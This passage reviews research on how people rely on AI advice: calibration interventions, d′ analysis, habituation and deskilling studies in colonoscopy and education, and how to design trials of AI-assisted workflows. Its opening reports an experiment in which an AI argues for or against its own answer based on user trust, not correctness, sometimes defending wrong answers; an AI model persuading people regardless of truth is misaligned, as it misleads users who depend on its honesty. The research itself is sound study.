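The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The approach also worked when a real language model gave the advice.

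The AI's arguments depended on the user's trust and not on whether its answer was right, so it sometimes argued for a wrong answer. The method can still help, because people lose accuracy when their willingness to follow the AI changes for no good reason. The two users compared earlier were equally discerning and differed only in that willingness. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the more willing user scored 74% and the other 56%. If changes in trust moved a single user between those two levels of willingness, keeping her at the higher one would raise her accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

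For now, the method would be hard to use at work because it relied on users reporting their trust after every problem. Few would tolerate this, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone.

### Better judgement or only more caution?

A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people follow the AI less, which is an improvement only if the advice was bad. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks (2026)* describes such a reduction in its title. The measure *d′* separates better judgement from caution because it shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. The table gives *d′* calculated from the group averages in two of the experiments above. The last column shows how often the advice must be wrong before the remedy prevents more mistakes than it causes.

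| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* | Advice must be wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, logic questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 | 0% |
| Highlighting, logic questions | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 0.26 → 0.36 | 44% |
| Answer left out, logic questions | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.53 | 30% |
| Answer left out, jars | 91% → 67% | 85% → 57% | 0.30 → 0.26 | 46% |
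| Text about ChatGPT, maths puzzles | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% | 0.73 → 0.37 | 71% |

For the logic questions and jars, the percentages cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out the answer on the jars made people much more cautious but no better at judging the advice. The text about ChatGPT made students more cautious and, if anything, worse at judging the advice. Only the disclaimer improved both kinds of decision, and only on the logic questions.

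The changes most likely to improve users' judgement give them information about the specific answer they are reading, such as an explanation that exposes a mistake or a confidence score that is low when the AI is likely to be wrong. A general warning or a delay doesn't provide this information, so it can help only if it gets people to use what they already know, and the students solving the maths puzzles often didn't know enough for this to work.

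Planted errors make caution look better than it would be in normal use. Half the advice on the logic questions and maths puzzles was wrong, far more than most people would accept from a tool they use every day. If the advice were wrong in only 10% of the cases where it conflicts with the user's own answer, highlighting would prevent about 2 mistakes per 100 conflicts and cause about 13, at the rates in the table. Highlighting would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true when the wrong recommendation leads to a missed cancer, but it is unlikely to be true when it leads to an error in a product description.

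## What changes when people use the AI again and again?

Experiments with AI advice are usually short, but a person who uses an AI at work may see its advice thousands of times, and her response to it can change. She may check the advice less and less because it is usually right, a sign of growing automation bias. She may start ignoring it after too many useless warnings, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Or she may learn when to follow it, as players of the assembly-line game did within one session. An afternoon-long trial can't show which of these will happen over a year.

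Few researchers have studied what changes when people use an AI repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials published since January 2023 that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's advice. Only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or lasted after the advice stopped. Yet every trial gave at least some people the advice more than once, and in the median trial each person made 28 decisions.

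### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of an AI at a given point in a trial. Suppose that at that point, people who have never had the AI are right 70% of the time, and people using it for the first time are right 80% of the time. Accuracy is 74% for people who have had it for every case so far, and 66% for people who had it for every earlier case but don't have it now.

| Effect | What it compares | Example |
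|---|---|---|
| Global, *τ* | AI on every case so far, with never having had it | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate, *δ* | First use of the AI, with never having had it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation, *Δ* | AI on every case so far, with first use | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Skilling, *λ* | AI just withdrawn, with never having had it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect, because the result on first use cancels out:

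*δ* + *Δ* = (80 − 70) + (74 − 80) = 74 − 70 = *τ*

A hospital that tested this AI on first-time users would expect a gain of 10 points and end up with 4. But if users do 5 points worse with an AI at first and then gain 8 as they get used to it, a short trial would lead the hospital to reject a tool that eventually adds 3 points. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that users of such a tool should practise on realistic cases before they use it on real ones.

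A negative habituation effect could mean that users have become too trusting of the AI or too dismissive of it, and these problems need opposite remedies. To find out which has happened, Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users. Researchers could also check whether users now follow more of the AI's wrong advice or less of its correct advice.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, so all four effects compare different people at the same moment. Suppose that first-time users gained 14 points from the AI at the start of the trial, and that its global effect is 4 points by the end. Part of this 10-point drop may come from practice at the task. If people who have practised without the AI gain 10 points when they first get it at the end of the trial, practice accounts for 4 points of the drop and habituation for the other 6.

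If regular users in the example lost the AI, their accuracy would fall from 74% to 66%. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this 8-point drop the tool-removal cost. It is larger than the AI's benefit, which is only 4 points compared with never having the AI. The tool-removal cost equals *τ* − *λ*, so it overstates the benefit whenever earlier use of the AI makes people less accurate without it.

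### Starting and stopping at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to measure all four effects in one trial. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the AI throughout and others never to have it. The rest either gain or lose access at staggered times. Hospitals already run stepped wedge trials, which have staggered starts but no staggered stops.

In the third week of a five-week trial, for example, some people have had the AI from the beginning, some have not had it yet, some are just getting it and some are just losing it. Comparing these groups gives the four effects for week 3. Someone who got the AI in week 2 is left out of this comparison because she is neither a first-time user nor someone who has had the AI from the start.

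The design therefore needs many participants. Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the best split, in a trial with five periods, about 12% of people would have the AI throughout, 15% would never have it, 42% would get it later and 30% would lose it. In the last period, only the 27% who never switched count towards the global effect. Everyone counts in an ordinary trial, where one group always has the AI and the other never does, so that design is better for researchers who need only the global effect.

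### Switching the AI on and off from case to case

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomized individual decisions, so the same person had the AI for some cases and not for others. This is efficient because each person serves as her own comparison. But if people's behaviour adapts as they use the AI, comparing their assisted and unassisted cases does not show how working with the AI all the time differs from never having had it.

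In the example, if people who have the AI for half their cases adapt half as much as people who always have it, they are right 77% of the time with the AI, halfway between 80% and 74%. Without it they are right 68% of the time, halfway between 70% and 66%. The trial would therefore estimate a benefit of 9 points when the true global effect is 4, and adding participants would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

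The error can also go in the opposite direction. Wang and Baiocchi calculated it for three simple models of how people adapt, all of which assume that earlier use changes only how people treat the advice, not how well they decide without it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of cases with the AI, and *β* the most that repeated use can change how often people agree with it. The table gives the error in a long trial on decisions with two options, with an example in which the AI is right 80% of the time and available for half the cases, and *β* is 20 percentage points up or down.

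| How people adapt | Error in the estimated benefit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with the AI more, whether it is right or wrong | −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*β* | 6 points too low |
| They agree less after seeing it make mistakes (*β* is negative) | −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)(1 − *a*)*β* | 1.2 points too high |
| They agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − *p*)*β* | 10 points too low |

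In the first row, growing automation bias raises accuracy. If people agree with the AI in 20 more cases out of 100, they gain 16 right answers and lose 4, a net gain of 12. People who have the AI only half the time develop half the habit and gain 6, so the trial understates the gain by 6. If the AI were wrong more often than right, the same habit would lower accuracy, and the trial would make the AI look better than it is.

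The stepped double wedge design avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier. In simulations of the first kind of adaptation, its estimate of the global effect had a smaller total error than the estimate from case-by-case randomization only in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers when *β* was 20 points, about 833 when *β* was 10 points, and about 3,678 when *β* was 5 points. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. For most trials of that size, randomizing case by case may still estimate the global effect more accurately, unless people adapt strongly or learn to tell right advice from wrong. But it can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

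Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes an AI that recommends one decision and stays the same during the trial. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types and may adapt to that person over time, so the user and the chatbot can both change at once. How to define the four effects for that case is still an open problem.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A negative skilling effect can be a sign of deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines as the decline of an existing skill through lack of use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some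 days and not on others, at random. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the AI. This 6-point drop (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

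With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations during the same months. Someone comparing only the days with and without AI would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points, but both rates were below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomized trials may likewise come from doctors doing worse than usual when the AI was off. However, the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance.

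The study is observational, since nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to get the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations as before. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had happened to have a few unusually good months.

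*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and that two other measures did not fall significantly. The first, the average number of adenomas per examination, went from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally as large as the drop in the main measure, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The second, the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, did not change.

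Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when working without the AI. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if they cannot manage without the AI when necessary. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors do with and without it.

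A later study found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, this was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better or worse than before the AI. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

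Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any harm might be temporary. But the Norwegian study wasn't randomized either, and the less experienced doctors had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to depend on it.

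A third study, by Okumura and others, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI held steady. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But ordinary learning over those three years could again have masked some harm.

Observational evidence from schools is less reassuring. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and others that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The estimates depend on the assumption that, without AI, these students would have progressed much like students who had not yet started using it.

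### Randomized experiments

Random assignment removes most of these doubts about cause, but the randomized experiments are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomized experiments with online participants. One group worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked on the same questions without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more questions. Participants could skip any question. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?".

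| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing the AI | Solved, never had the AI | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped, never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point difference in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test, and the difference shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance, although it was clear in the reading experiment.

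In the repeat experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison can't show that hints are harmless. Those who had the AI but didn't use it did better than the group without it (77%), which suggests that they were more able or motivated to begin with.

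One comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The researchers randomized how much each request cost, which changed how often people asked, but the people in this comparison chose for themselves whether to ask.

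Other randomized experiments had results similar to those of Liu and colleagues. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI access understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster.

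### Lost skill or missed practice?

None of these experiments shows that people lost a skill they already had. The comparison groups were practising, and people who got their answers from an AI practised less. Suppose everyone starts with a score of 60%. After a week, people who practised alone score 75%, people who practised with an AI score 65%, and people who did nothing still score 60%. The AI group has improved by 5 points, even though it is 10 points behind the group that practised alone.

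Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that does not practise at all, and testing people on new material after a delay. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so some of the difference may come from the surprise of losing the AI, and nobody knows whether the difference would last until the next day. Trattner also cites an experiment by Karny and others in which an AI improved people's decisions while they had it, with no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

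A student who misses practice never learns what the exercise was meant to teach, which can matter as much as losing a skill. Missed practice matters less at first for an experienced doctor, who has already learned the skill. The school and programming results are therefore weak evidence about what will happen to experts.

Missed practice could add up if using an AI once makes people more likely to use it again. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) randomly assigned people to do two tasks with an AI or alone. Those who started with the AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Experience did not make people better at judging how much effort the AI saved.

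AI can also build skills when it is part of the teaching. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 336 medical students in China to a 25-minute lesson on lung scans, either with AI annotations that the lecturer explained one by one or without them. The students then judged whether growths on 30 scans were cancerous, with or without the AI. Each right answer added the student's confidence (from 1 to 10) to the score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. Among students tested without the AI, those who had trained with it scored 22 points higher on a scale from −300 to 300, but they also missed a larger share of the cancers.

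Training with the AI also changed how students used it in the test. Students who had trained with it followed 84.5% of its correct advice, compared with 77.2% for those who had trained without it. The two groups rejected about the same share of its wrong advice (65.5% and 66.7%). Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by *d′*, was about 1.4 with AI training and 1.2 without.

The form of help matters in ordinary practice too. In the trial by Bastani and others, a version of the AI tutor that guided students instead of giving them answers avoided most of the harm to exam performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that restricting answers in this way has prevented losses but has not made students better than those who practise without AI. In its own experiment, feedback that drew people's attention to how they were learning led them to leave less of the thinking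 to the AI.

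## How should a controlled study of an AI-assisted workflow be set up?

Many of the experiments described so far leave a question open because of an early design choice. Some never tested the AI alone, for example, and others changed the model and the workflow at the same time. Suppose a clinic wants to avoid such gaps when it tests an AI that helps nurses sort patients' messages into urgent and not urgent.

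### The decision and the estimand

The clinic might be deciding whether to buy the AI, which of two AIs to buy, when nurses should see its verdict, or whether to let it sort messages without them. Each decision needs a different comparison. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, start from the choice between keeping a joint workflow and using people or AI alone. Under their rule, an organisation should keep the joint workflow only if its average result is better than both alternatives by whatever margin the organisation requires.

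Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and skin images in six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. A study without an AI-only condition would have favoured the joint workflow every time. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people working with the AI solved 31.11% of the tasks, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the AI alone.

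The next step is to write down the estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate. For the clinic, it could be the difference between nurses with the AI and nurses without it in the share of messages they sort correctly, measured on the clinic's usual mix of messages in the third month of use. The difference on the first day, or on difficult messages only, is a different estimand and may be larger or smaller.

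Researchers also have to decide whether the estimand is the effect of having access to the AI or the effect of using it, since some nurses with access will ignore it. Suppose access raises accuracy by 3 points on average, but only 60% of the nurses with access use the AI. If access makes no difference to the others, the average gain among users is 5 points. The clinic can give nurses access but can't make them use the AI, so the 3-point gain matters more when it decides whether to buy.

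### The arms

To test for synergy, the clinic needs three arms: nurses with the AI, nurses without it, and the AI alone. The AI-alone arm takes little work when the AI gives a finished verdict, because the researchers only have to record that verdict for every message. With a chatbot, they also have to decide who writes the prompts, a choice that made a large difference in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

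Nurses in the control arm should have whatever they would use if the clinic didn't buy the AI. Their screen should look the same as the one in the AI arm, except with the AI's part switched off. Otherwise, a gain could come from a better layout rather than the AI.

One experiment can sometimes supply all three comparisons without a separate arm for each. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how to do this when a person makes every decision and researchers randomly show or hide the AI's recommendation in each case. Their method can also evaluate decision rules that nobody used in the experiment. They applied it to their own experiment on a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, where letting an algorithm decide alone would be hard to justify.

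An organisation that already runs the joint workflow sees only the joint result. To find out how a person or the AI would have done alone, it must have one of them redo some of the tasks, which Khosravi and Huo call a replay. They choose replays at random, but make them more likely where the result is hard to predict and where the comparison needs more evidence, and less likely where a replay is expensive. The analysis corrects for these unequal chances, so if a task had a one-in-five chance of a replay, what is learned from the replay counts five times.

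In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, this method correctly concluded that the joint workflow beat both alternatives in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method at the same cost. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39% versus 44%).

### Crossing two models with two workflows

If the clinic buys a better model and redesigns the nurses' screen at the same time, it can't tell which change helped. A two-by-two design separates the effects directly by randomly assigning each person to one of the four combinations of two models and two workflows. The table gives invented results for two models, one right 75% of the time and the other 85%.

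| | Nurse sees the verdict first | Nurse answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (75% accurate) | 76% | 77% |
| Newer model (85% accurate) | 79% | 84% |

A study with only the first and last of these four groups would measure a gain of 8 points, but how much of it the clinic attributed to the model would depend on which change it made first. Starting from the older model with the verdict first, changing the model and then the workflow would attribute 3 points to the model and 5 to the workflow. Changing the workflow first would attribute 7 to the model and 1 to the workflow. With all four groups, the clinic can measure the newer model's gain in each workflow, which is 3 points if the verdict comes first and 7 if nurses answer first. The 4-point difference between those gains is the interaction.

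The accuracy equation helps explain the smaller gain. Suppose nurses who saw the older model's verdict first followed 88% of its right answers and corrected 40% of its errors, which gives their score of 76%. At the same rates, they would have scored 80.8% with the newer model. They scored 79%, almost 2 points lower, because they relied on the newer model differently. Researchers can make this calculation only if they record what each nurse did with each verdict.

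The trials of GPT-4 with physicians by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues differed in more than workflow, so comparing them cannot isolate the workflow's effect. Randomly assigning physicians to either workflow within one trial would have isolated it, and adding a second model would have shown whether the benefit depends on the model.

### What to randomize

Researchers can randomize people, single decisions, or whole workplaces. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 69% randomized people, 19% randomized decisions and 4% randomized groups of decision-makers. For the clinic, randomizing nurses is the natural choice because each nurse would then have the AI for all her messages or for none.

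Randomizing single messages needs fewer nurses, but it gives a biased estimate if using the AI changes how a nurse handles later messages. To measure that change, the clinic can use a stepped double wedge design, in which nurses gain and lose the AI at staggered times. If nurses on the same ward discuss the AI or compete for the same appointments, one nurse's access can affect another's decisions, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole wards or sites. That requires more nurses because those who work together tend to have similar results.

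When people use AI help in separate sessions, researchers can randomize each session. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did this in a psychotherapy class where students practised on simulated clients. It also used a two-by-two design: after each session, students either got AI feedback or did not, and reflected on either the whole session or single utterances, with a 25% chance of each combination. This design estimates the immediate effect of one session's feedback, whatever came before, but not the effect of a whole term with or without feedback. Students chose when to start sessions, so keen students contributed more data.

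### Stand-ins for users and for the AI

Three-quarters of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review took place in a laboratory or used written cases. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the participants in such studies are often non-experts playing the part of real decision-makers.

Online crowd workers are a reasonable choice when they resemble the eventual users, as they might for a consumer chatbot, or when the study tests something most people have in common, such as whether they notice a confidence score. The clinic could use them to reject a confusing display before taking up nurses' time, but not to estimate how much nurses will gain, because the gain depends on what nurses already know.

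An organisation's own staff can also be a poor stand-in for the users a study is about. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), some people who had run uplift studies warned that employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than those users. Colleagues may also help one another when the study is meant to measure what each can do alone.

Participants' skill with AI matters too. Most of these interviewees thought that a study of the most an AI could contribute should use participants trained to work with it. McCaslin and colleagues add that training only the AI group could also teach that group something about the task, which would inflate the AI's apparent benefit. Training both groups avoids this. A study of ordinary use should give people only the training they would get at work.

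Researchers can also replace the AI with advice prepared in advance. This is defensible when they want to know how people respond to a particular pattern of advice, because they can change one feature and hold the rest constant, whereas two real models would rarely differ in only one feature. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) randomly assigned 110 people to five versions of an AI. Four were right 66% of the time and differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy in these four groups ranged from 67% to 78%, and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, but its users also reached 78%.

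Prepared advice can show how much a particular product will help only if its errors match the product's in number and kind. It is also unsuitable for studying a chatbot whose answers depend on what the user types.

### Tasks and incentives

The messages should be a random sample of those the clinic receives, or the researchers should be able to weight the results to match the clinic's usual mix. If they add urgent messages or plant errors in the AI's verdicts, they learn more about rare mistakes, but the unweighted average no longer estimates accuracy in the clinic's normal work.

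The task must also leave room for improvement. A study can't show a benefit if nearly all nurses sort the messages correctly without help, or if the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing a long task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers can then see where the AI helps, and a participant who fails early still provides information about the later steps.

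Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of people who use an AI's forecast to decide whether to book a flight. Under one scoring rule, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking earns 80 cents if the flight is delayed and loses 50 cents if it isn't. With these payoffs, people should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

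Under a simpler rule that takes away 50 cents for every wrong choice, participants should book if the chance of a delay is below 50%. Booking at 40% is therefore sensible under this rule but not under the first. Researchers who pay people by one rule and judge them by the other will mistake sensible behaviour for bias. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants the rule and using it for both payment and evaluation.

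Participants may need to know more than the rule. In another version of the flight study, people know the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support such a claim.

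When a study is meant to represent highly motivated people, McCaslin and colleagues suggest motivating participants with an hourly rate that suits their skills and bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses can give participants a reason to break the rules, for example by using a forbidden AI.

### Outcomes and records

The researchers should choose one primary outcome before they collect data. If they measure accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction and choose afterwards, they can nearly always find something that improved. For the clinic, plain accuracy may be the wrong choice, since missing an urgent message does more harm than a false alarm. A score that counts one missed emergency as, say, ten false alarms would be closer to what the clinic cares about. Anyone who grades the work shouldn't know which arm it came from.

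To measure reliance, the study also needs a record of each case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each correct. If nurses see the AI's verdict before judging a message themselves, the study has no record of their own judgement. Control-arm results on the same messages can show how hard each message was without help, but not what a particular nurse would have said.

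Researchers should also record what the AI would have recommended even when nurses can't see it, as Wang and Baiocchi point out. Suppose showing the recommendation raises the share of decisions that match it from 70% to 80%, and raises accuracy from 75% to 81%. If no nurse rejects a recommendation she would have matched without seeing it, then showing it changed 10 decisions in every 100, for a net gain of 6 correct decisions. With two possible answers, it must have corrected 8 decisions and made 2 wrong.

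Researchers studying a chatbot should record the whole conversation, the time of each message and the exact version of the model. Bean and colleagues needed the conversations to find that users left out symptoms.

### The analysis plan

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly register a written plan that fixes the comparisons, the reasons for excluding participants and the statistical model. Exclusions need particular care because an AI can help weak participants pass a screening test that similar people without it fail, as happened in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues.

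The statistical model has to account for repeated decisions by the same nurse or about the same message. These decisions are not independent, because some nurses are better than others and some messages are easier than others. A common solution is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how each study arm changes the odds of a correct decision while accounting for differences between nurses and between messages.

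*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used models of this kind to compare people alone, AI alone and three ways of combining them on cases where confidence was low. One combination's odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times those of people alone and 2.6 times those of the AI alone. The three combinations did not differ detectably. The paper also adjusted for making many comparisons at once, which raises the risk of a false finding.

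### How many people?

Suppose nurses alone sort 75% of messages correctly and the clinic wants to be able to detect a rise to 85%. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01, or about 250 decisions per arm.

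If each nurse judges *m* messages and the correlation between her results is *r*, the clinic needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many decisions. With ten messages per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 470 decisions from 47 nurses in each arm.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Threshold | Independent decisions per arm | People per arm, ten cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | 0.05 | about 250 | 47 |
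| 75% and 85% | 0.005 | about 420 | 80 |
| 82% and 85% | 0.05 | about 2,400 | 456 |
| 82% and 85% | 0.005 | about 4,070 | 773 |

The required number of people depends on the square of the difference, so small differences require many more people. A 3-point difference between two workflows could easily matter to a clinic that handles thousands of messages, but few studies could detect it. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people who made 28 decisions each. With that many decisions per person and the same correlation, telling 82% from 85% would take about 317 people in each arm.

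Having each nurse judge more messages does little to reduce the number of nurses needed. If each nurse judged 30 messages instead of ten, the clinic would still need 32 nurses per arm to tell 75% from 85%, and no number of messages would bring this below 25. The study also needs many different messages, because if all the nurses judge the same ten, the results will be precise for those ten but a poor guide to the rest of the clinic's mail. If an AI is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 40 messages has a margin of error of about 12 points, however many nurses take part.

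A study meant to show that a joint workflow beats both people alone and AI alone needs enough evidence for the harder of the two comparisons. By Khosravi and Huo's formula, a study needs up to about 40% more tasks to have an 80% chance of passing both tests than to have an 80% chance of passing the harder one.

Detecting an interaction takes even more people. In the invented two-by-two results, the newer model adds 5 points on average across the two workflows, and researchers estimate that average by comparing half of all participants with the other half. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the participants, so its estimate is much noisier. Detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large. On the assumptions above, the clinic would need about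 98 nurses in each of the four groups to detect the 5-point average effect, and about 615 in each group to detect the 4-point interaction.

Estimates of interactions in actual studies are often imprecise for this reason. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested several kinds of AI support for identifying birds and estimated how much more each helped when the AI was right than when it was wrong. For one kind, the ratio was 6.2, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 14.2. This is clear evidence of an interaction, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

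Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating the study before recruiting anyone. The clinic can do this with an ideal nurse who makes the best possible use of the AI. If even she would gain only 2 points, recruiting more nurses won't help, and the study needs a different task or a better AI.

### Five principles and 33 guidelines

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and called for shared frameworks to guide researchers' choice of tasks, AI assistance and measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four come from a standard textbook on experiments and the fifth from the open-science movement.

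| Principle | Question | How the clinic could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure what it is meant to? | It measures speed when it cares about safe sorting |
| Internal validity | Did access to the AI cause the difference? | Only nurses with the AI get a redesigned screen |
| External validity | Which people, tasks and systems do the results apply to? | Only nurses who like AI take part |
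| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there an effect, and how certain is its size? | It recruits 15 nurses |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check and repeat the work? | It doesn't report which model it used |

Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. A perfectly randomized study of the wrong outcome still answers the wrong question.

The guidelines cover most of the choices above in more detail. For example, under them researchers should measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before randomizing them, and balance the arms on both. The guidelines' template for stating a result includes the people and task, the kind of access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which more evidence is needed.

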